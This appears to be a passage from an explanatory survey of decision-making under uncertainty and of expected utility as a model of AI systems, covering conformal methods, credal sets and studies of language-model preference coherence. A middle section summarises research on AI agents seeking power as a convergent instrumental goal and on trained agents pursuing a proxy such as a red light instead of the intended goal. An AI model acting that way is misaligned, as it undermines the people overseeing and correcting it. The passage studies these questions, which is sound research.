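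Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with the losses from severe mistakes multiplied by ten. As $\alpha$ grew, the earlier method's average loss rose sharply, while their method's stayed stable and the method almost eliminated the worst mistakes. Its average loss nearly matched that of a calibrated model using the ordinary expected loss rule. Once the losses were severe enough, that rule needed no correction to keep average loss low. With the new losses, if the only possibilities are that the patient is healthy or has COVID-19, doing nothing stops being the best act when the probability of COVID-19 reaches about 6%.

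The formula assumes that the set has 95% coverage for each kind of patient. Conformal methods generally guarantee 95% coverage only on average over patients, so a treatment can be dangerous even when the guarantee holds. Suppose 90% of patients get tablets and 10% get surgery. If the tablets fall short of their guaranteed utility for 1% of the patients who take them, surgery could fall short for 41% of its patients and the guaranteed utility would still be met for 95% of patients overall.

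Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each act. This is difficult because the prediction sets determine who gets surgery, so changing the sets also changes the group they have to cover. Their method handles this but is more cautious, since it may fall back on a safe default in borderline cases. In tests on two real datasets, it brought the error rate for each act much closer to its target and kept utility competitive.

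When the act influences the outcome, as the bank's interest rate does, a single set of likely outcomes isn't enough. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives each act its own set and compares the worst cases. It calls this a natural instinct that needs justification, because a guarantee about outcomes under the acts people actually took doesn't automatically extend to other acts.

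### Choosing without exact utilities or a list of states

Utilities can be as uncertain as probabilities. Jansen and Rodemann describe a job seeker with three offers, whose pay and benefits depend on which of four economic scenarios occurs. She can rank the scenarios by likelihood but can't give their probabilities. She prefers more pay with at least the same benefits, but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

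Many probabilities and utility functions fit what she has said, and no offer beats another under all of them. A less demanding test is whether some utility function consistent with her preferences makes an offer the best under every allowed set of probabilities. Only the first of the three offers passes. This gives her a reason to favour it, though other utility functions that fit her preferences equally well may rank a different offer first.

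All the rules so far also need a list of states. Adding a state for "anything else" doesn't help much, because nobody can say what each act would lead to in it. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Decision Theory*, replace the list with a record of what people did and what happened. Their example is an employee who can clock out with any of five coloured cards, each of which adds an unpredictable sum to a canteen account. After using each card five times, the employee has this record:

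| Card | Sums received, in euros | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3, 1, 6, 2, 5 | 3.4 |
| Blue | 1, 7, 2, 1, 3 | 2.8 |
| Green | 5, 2, 1, 7, 0 | 3.0 |
| Yellow | 2, 1, 3, 0, 4 | 2.0 |
| Black | 1, 2, 1, 3, 0 | 1.4 |

An *empirical choice function* takes such a record and returns the acts that the evidence doesn't rule out. If utility is proportional to money, only red remains. If the employee will say only that more money is better, red, blue and green remain. Yellow is ruled out because, when each act's five sums are sorted from lowest to highest, each of red's is larger than yellow's in the same position, so red has a higher average utility under every increasing utility function. Blue and green each have a top payment of 7, which is more than any of red's, so each has a higher average utility than red under some increasing utility functions.

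The method works only if the record is a fair sample of what each act leads to. Jansen and colleagues give an example in which it fails. During the trial month, the machine enters a generous state whenever the employee uses the red card, and a mean state otherwise, so red always pays €4 and the other cards pay €2 or €3. Afterwards the machine's state is random, and red pays less than every other card in every state. An employee who relied on the record would therefore choose the worst card, however long the trial lasted.

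They also tried the method on prompts. They asked the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to explain the board game Go in exactly 20 words, wording the request neutrally 11 times, politely 14 times and rudely 10 times. They scored each answer automatically on how predictable its wording was and how well it fitted the prompt. No tone beat another under every way of valuing the two measures, so the method excluded none of them.

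A statistical test then rejected the hypothesis that polite or rude prompts were better than neutral ones in this strict sense. The result held even if up to about 15% of the answers for each wording didn't come from a fair sample. Jansen and colleagues rightly call the exercise a proof of concept, since it rests on 35 answers to one question. They also read the first result as a sign that politeness has little effect, but that doesn't follow, because two prompts can produce very different answers and both survive as long as each does better in some respect.

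### Caution, arbitrary sets and changes of plan

Critics usually object that worst-case rules, like Wald's minimax, are too cautious when faults are rare. Ignorance makes this worse, because the case for sounding the alarm grows with the highest fault rate the operator considers possible, however unlikely that rate is. The best reply is that a limit of 0.95 on the expected loss is worth having when a single failure could be ruinous and there is no time to learn more. But when an alarm makes thousands of decisions, the operator can record the outcomes and narrow the range of possible fault rates.

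Critics also object that the set is arbitrary. Lowering the upper end of the operator's range from 0.28 to 0.23 reduces the worst case for silence to 0.92 and reverses the maxmin decision. Defenders can answer that a single probability is at least as arbitrary, and that some ranges come from known facts, such as the share of inspection records that are missing. The second answer doesn't help with a radius or a value of $\alpha$ that a developer picked by convention. The practical remedy is to try several sets and see whether the decision changes.

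Worst-case rules can also lead people to abandon their own plans. Suppose someone bets on "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn because its worst-case chance of winning is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for "red or yellow". The host then draws a ball and truthfully says it isn't yellow. If the bettor updates every distribution in the credal set, the chance of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of red from 1/3 to 1, so the bettor would pay a small fee to swap black for red. Since both original bets would have won on yellow, the bettor has now paid for "red or yellow", the bet they turned down at the start.

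Someone with a single prior who updates it by Bayes' theorem never has this problem. The bettor could resolve in advance not to swap, but would then have to turn down a bet they have come to prefer, like the academic who faces the dean's last offer. The bettor could instead enlarge the credal set so that the chance of yellow and the odds of red against black can vary independently. The worst-case chance of "black or yellow" then falls to 0, and the bettor chooses "red or yellow" from the start. That removes the conflict, but the enlarged set includes distributions in which red has a probability other than 1/3, although the bettor knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red.

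## Expected utility as a model and a test of AI systems

Besides using expected utility as a rule for making decisions, researchers use it to describe AI systems and predict what they will do. Someone who says that a system maximises expected utility may mean that its developers trained it to achieve a high expected score, that some utility function fits its behaviour, or that the system represents a utility function internally and chooses acts because they score well on it. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need very different evidence.

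### Training, fitting and pursuing

Suppose engineers train a robot by rewarding it for driving to whichever machine is faulty, and in every training run the faulty machine has a flashing red light. A robot that looks for faults earns the same reward as one that looks for red lights, or one that follows a table listing a move for every camera image in the training runs, even though the table represents no goal. The engineers can't tell from the reward which robot they have, and may find out only when a machine that isn't faulty has a red light. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, that agents often don't adopt their training reward as a goal, especially in surroundings unlike those in training.

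Finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour shows little, because any choices fit some utility function if the outcomes are divided finely enough, as with Allais's lotteries. For example, an alarm that sounds only on odd dates maximises utility if its utility can depend on the date. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by letting utility depend only on the act and the unknown state.

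With that restriction, the description can fail. Suppose an alarm sounds when the probability of a fault is 0.1 or 0.3, but not when it is 0.2. The difference in expected utility between sounding and staying silent changes linearly with the probability, so if sounding is better at 0.1 and 0.3, it must also be better at 0.2. The only utilities that fit this alarm make the two acts equally good at every probability.

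Real choices are also noisy, so a utility function alone doesn't predict them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds assumptions about how far ahead the agent plans, how often it acts at random and whether it tends to repeat its last action. An alarm that stays silent at a probability of 0.3 might have a low loss for a miss, or it might be repeating its previous decision.

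### Would an agent with unknown goals seek power?

AI safety researchers often want to know what a capable agent would do even if nobody knows its goals. One common answer is that it would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines this argument using decision trees with a finite number of outcomes. Tarsney assumes the agent maximises expected utility, the standard account of instrumental rationality in this literature. This assumption doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent wants.

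Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by imagining that its utility function is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. Roughly, something is a *convergent instrumental goal* if an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to pursue it. Suppose one path lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B, while the other leads only to C. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it takes the first path with probability 2/3. The agent therefore tends to choose the path that leaves it more options, whatever the outcomes are.

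Tarsney also proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face. A ranking can fail, for example, when one option gives A for certain and the other gives an even chance of B or C. If most possible agents care about only one of the three outcomes, about a third of them choose A. If most want either of two outcomes and dislike the third, about two thirds choose A. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't tell which of these populations to assume.

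An option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every alternative under every utility function. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even then, the result describes a default tendency. Developers don't choose goals at random, and Tarsney thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of a system.

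### Does training produce maximisers?

Levine gives two reasons to expect trained agents to resemble expected utility maximisers. First, money pumps exploit agents with cyclic preferences, so competition may favour agents without such preferences. Second, reinforcement learning, the main way of training agents, scores their actions with an explicit numerical reward.

Tarsney is sceptical that optimisation removes every departure from expected utility. One reason for doubt is that training penalises only losses that occur. A delivery robot with cyclic preferences between three routes loses nothing if nobody charges it for switching. Incomplete preferences like Jane's are even harder to remove this way, because they needn't lead to any loss. The second reason has the same weakness as the red-light example, because a system can earn a high reward in training without pursuing that reward elsewhere.

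The classical picture also assumes unlimited computing power, both to update beliefs exactly and to search through an exponentially large number of possible futures. Levine calls this a serious drawback. An agent with ten possible acts at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ sequences to compare, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion per second. Any real agent must take shortcuts, and these can make its choices inconsistent.

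Levine describes an alternative model from neuroscience that allows for such limits. The agent approximates its beliefs with a simple family of distributions, and its goal is a probability distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive. It prefers plans that are likely to produce those observations and plans it expects to be informative. Without the preference for information, the agent would maximise expected utility, with $\log g$ as the utility of each observation. An exact maximiser would value information only for the better decisions it allows, whereas this agent values it directly, which takes less computation.

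It is therefore most reasonable to expect a system to choose consistently where inconsistency lowered its reward in training and the calculations were manageable. There is much less reason to expect this for choices that never came up in training.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

If an agent maximises expected utility, an observer might be able to predict its behaviour in new environments from its past choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much the observer can learn this way. They assume that the agent chooses the best act according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every act in the original environment. The observer sees the agent's acts, the circumstances and the resulting utilities, but not the model.

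In the medical example, an AI system chooses between an old and a new treatment, with a utility of 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. In the data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. For those patients, the new treatment always works and the old one works half the time. The system must now predict what will happen when it treats people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

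The data don't show how the other 60% would respond to treatment if a drug changed their blood pressure. The system's internal model could put the new treatment's success rate anywhere from 40% to 100%, and the old one's anywhere from 20% to 80%. The new treatment's advantage could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

In general, let $q_d$ be the share of the original cases that already had the new condition under act $d$, and let $m_d$ be the average utility among them, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent has no further information about the case, the observer can rule out act $d^*$ exactly when some other act $d$ satisfies

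$$q_d\,m_d \;>\; q_{d^*}m_{d^*}+(1-q_{d^*})$$

The left side is the lowest expected utility the agent could assign to $d$, and the right side is the highest it could assign to $d^*$. If 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure and the success rates among them were unchanged, the new treatment would have an expected utility of at least 0.90 and the old one at most 0.55. The observer could then be sure that the agent wouldn't choose the old treatment. With these success rates, the observer can be sure of this only if the share of original patients with good blood pressure is above two thirds.

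An approximate maximiser is harder to predict. If the system may accept an act whose expected utility is up to $\delta$ below the best, the left side must exceed the right by more than $\delta$ for the observer to rule out the old treatment. With the 90% share, this holds if $\delta$ is less than 0.35.

Observers can learn more if they can also change the environment. Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt well to many such changes. Suppose treatment A works only for type 1 patients, treatment B works for 30% of all patients, and the observer controls the share of type 1 patients. If the agent switches from B to A when that share reaches 0.5, it acts as though A works for 60% of type 1 patients, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

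If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.03, the agent could switch anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere from about 55% to 67%. In general, for small regrets, the error in the recovered causal model grows at most in proportion to the regret. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that determine the utility. When both the utility and the beliefs are unknown, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour, as with the two alarm operators in Savage's theory. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent stores the recovered model internally.

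### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in the choices of 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked the models which of two they preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome $x$ a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

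$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

This formula fitted larger models' choices better. Cycles occurred in less than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, the largest models gave the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

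These results are good evidence that a utility function can summarise many of the models' choices, but the evidence for completeness is weak. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively and consistently the models chose, but the models had to answer "A" or "B", so no answer could indicate that two outcomes were incomparable.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such utilities affect other behaviour. In seven models, fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models compared the resulting texts without knowing which outcome had been offered.

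When a model worked toward an outcome it had ranked highly, its work won 51.2% of comparisons with work it did for an outcome it had ranked low, which is consistent with no effect. Work written after a plea for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. The models also responded to some consequences. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work from a prompt that mentioned no sponsor.

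A utility function can therefore fit a model's stated choices without working as a goal in other tasks. The experiment doesn't rule out that the same utilities guide a model when its actions affect an outcome more directly.

### The effects of option order and wording

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected returns and standard deviations. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. When both options were identical, nine of the 12 strongly favoured one position, scoring below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating the positions alike.

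Favouring an option for its position breaks no axiom when the options are identical, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly equal in value. Buchanan and Foster removed this effect by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the differences in log-odds. After the correction, every model preferred options with a clearly higher return or lower risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.

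The correction helps find an underlying preference, but it can hide what users would see. Suppose being the better investment adds 1 to the log-odds that a model chooses an option, and being listed first adds 2. The corrected figure is 1, which corresponds to choosing the better investment 73% of the time. But if that investment is listed second, the model chooses the worse one 73% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues combine answers from both orders, which has the same limitation.

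Adding a clearly inferior third investment also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. If the odds change but the better option is still chosen more often, the choices can still fit expected utility.

Buchanan and Foster found that a quadratic utility function fitted the models' choices fairly well. It gives an investment with mean return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ a value of $\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$, where a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, but $\beta$ ranged from about 0.0031 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. With the lower $\beta$, an investment with a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% scores 6.9, while a safer one with a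 mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% scores 4.6. With the higher $\beta$, they score −1.4 and 3.6. The two models could therefore give opposite advice to a user who doesn't state an attitude to risk.

Improving an option is a harder test than swapping the order of the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A after A gets better. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. They counted a model's choices as consistent if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

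| Model | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the middle one in both conditions, which weakens the claim that consistency simply grows with scale. The test counts one small dip across seven versions as a failure, so these figures don't mean that a quarter or more of individual choices were inconsistent.

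Models also gave inconsistent valuations when the type of question changed. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If one room is worth $200 to the person and another $150, the person should be indifferent between them when the first costs $50 more. But when the researchers asked directly for the price change that would make the person indifferent, the answers showed large, persistent disagreements with the separate valuations, and no single set of dollar values fitted both. A system that learned utilities from one type of question could therefore recommend a different room from a system that used the other.

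### Do models act on their stated probabilities?

Expected utility also requires an agent to act on its probabilities. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in one group, and that group turns out to have the disease more often. The model's decisions then contain information that its stated probability left out.

Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's decision carries information about the true diagnosis beyond the probability it states, without assuming any particular utility function. They used four medical tasks and three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning. The decision carried some extra information in all 16 combinations, though usually only a little for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error of predictions by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high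 reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The way decisions changed with the stated probability clearly conflicted with every possible utility function in only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examines whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can explain a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. It tests nine models on kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a number inferred from one set of answers correctly ranked pairs of cases on the other answers about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

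Some of the prompts expressed the same decision in different words. A prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is at least 20%, that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. All three set the threshold for acting at 20%. Weaker models used different thresholds for different wordings, and often accepted bets only at a higher probability. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

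The probability a model states also depends on the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In two of the models, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in that reasoning. The probability a model states in one conversation may therefore differ from the one that fits its decision in another.

Small models had much more trouble. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with up to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets, using five pairs of error penalties and eight wordings. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same answer. Introducing the payoffs also shifted their stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, even though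 the evidence was the same. Asking the models to work through the calculation reduced contradictory decisions to 5–8% for three of them.

The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the act with the lowest expected loss. This improved direct answers in every group of tests. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of wording for the same decision, where between 16% and 43% of direct answers were still wrong.

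A model should sometimes decline to choose because it hasn't been told the cost of each error. In some cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. The untrained models, answering directly, identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, but models that had to both check for missing costs and make the decision still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of cases where both were given. Using one model to check the costs and another to make the decision gave the best overall results for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of responses correct. A response counted as correct if the decision followed from the stated probability, whether or not that probability was accurate.
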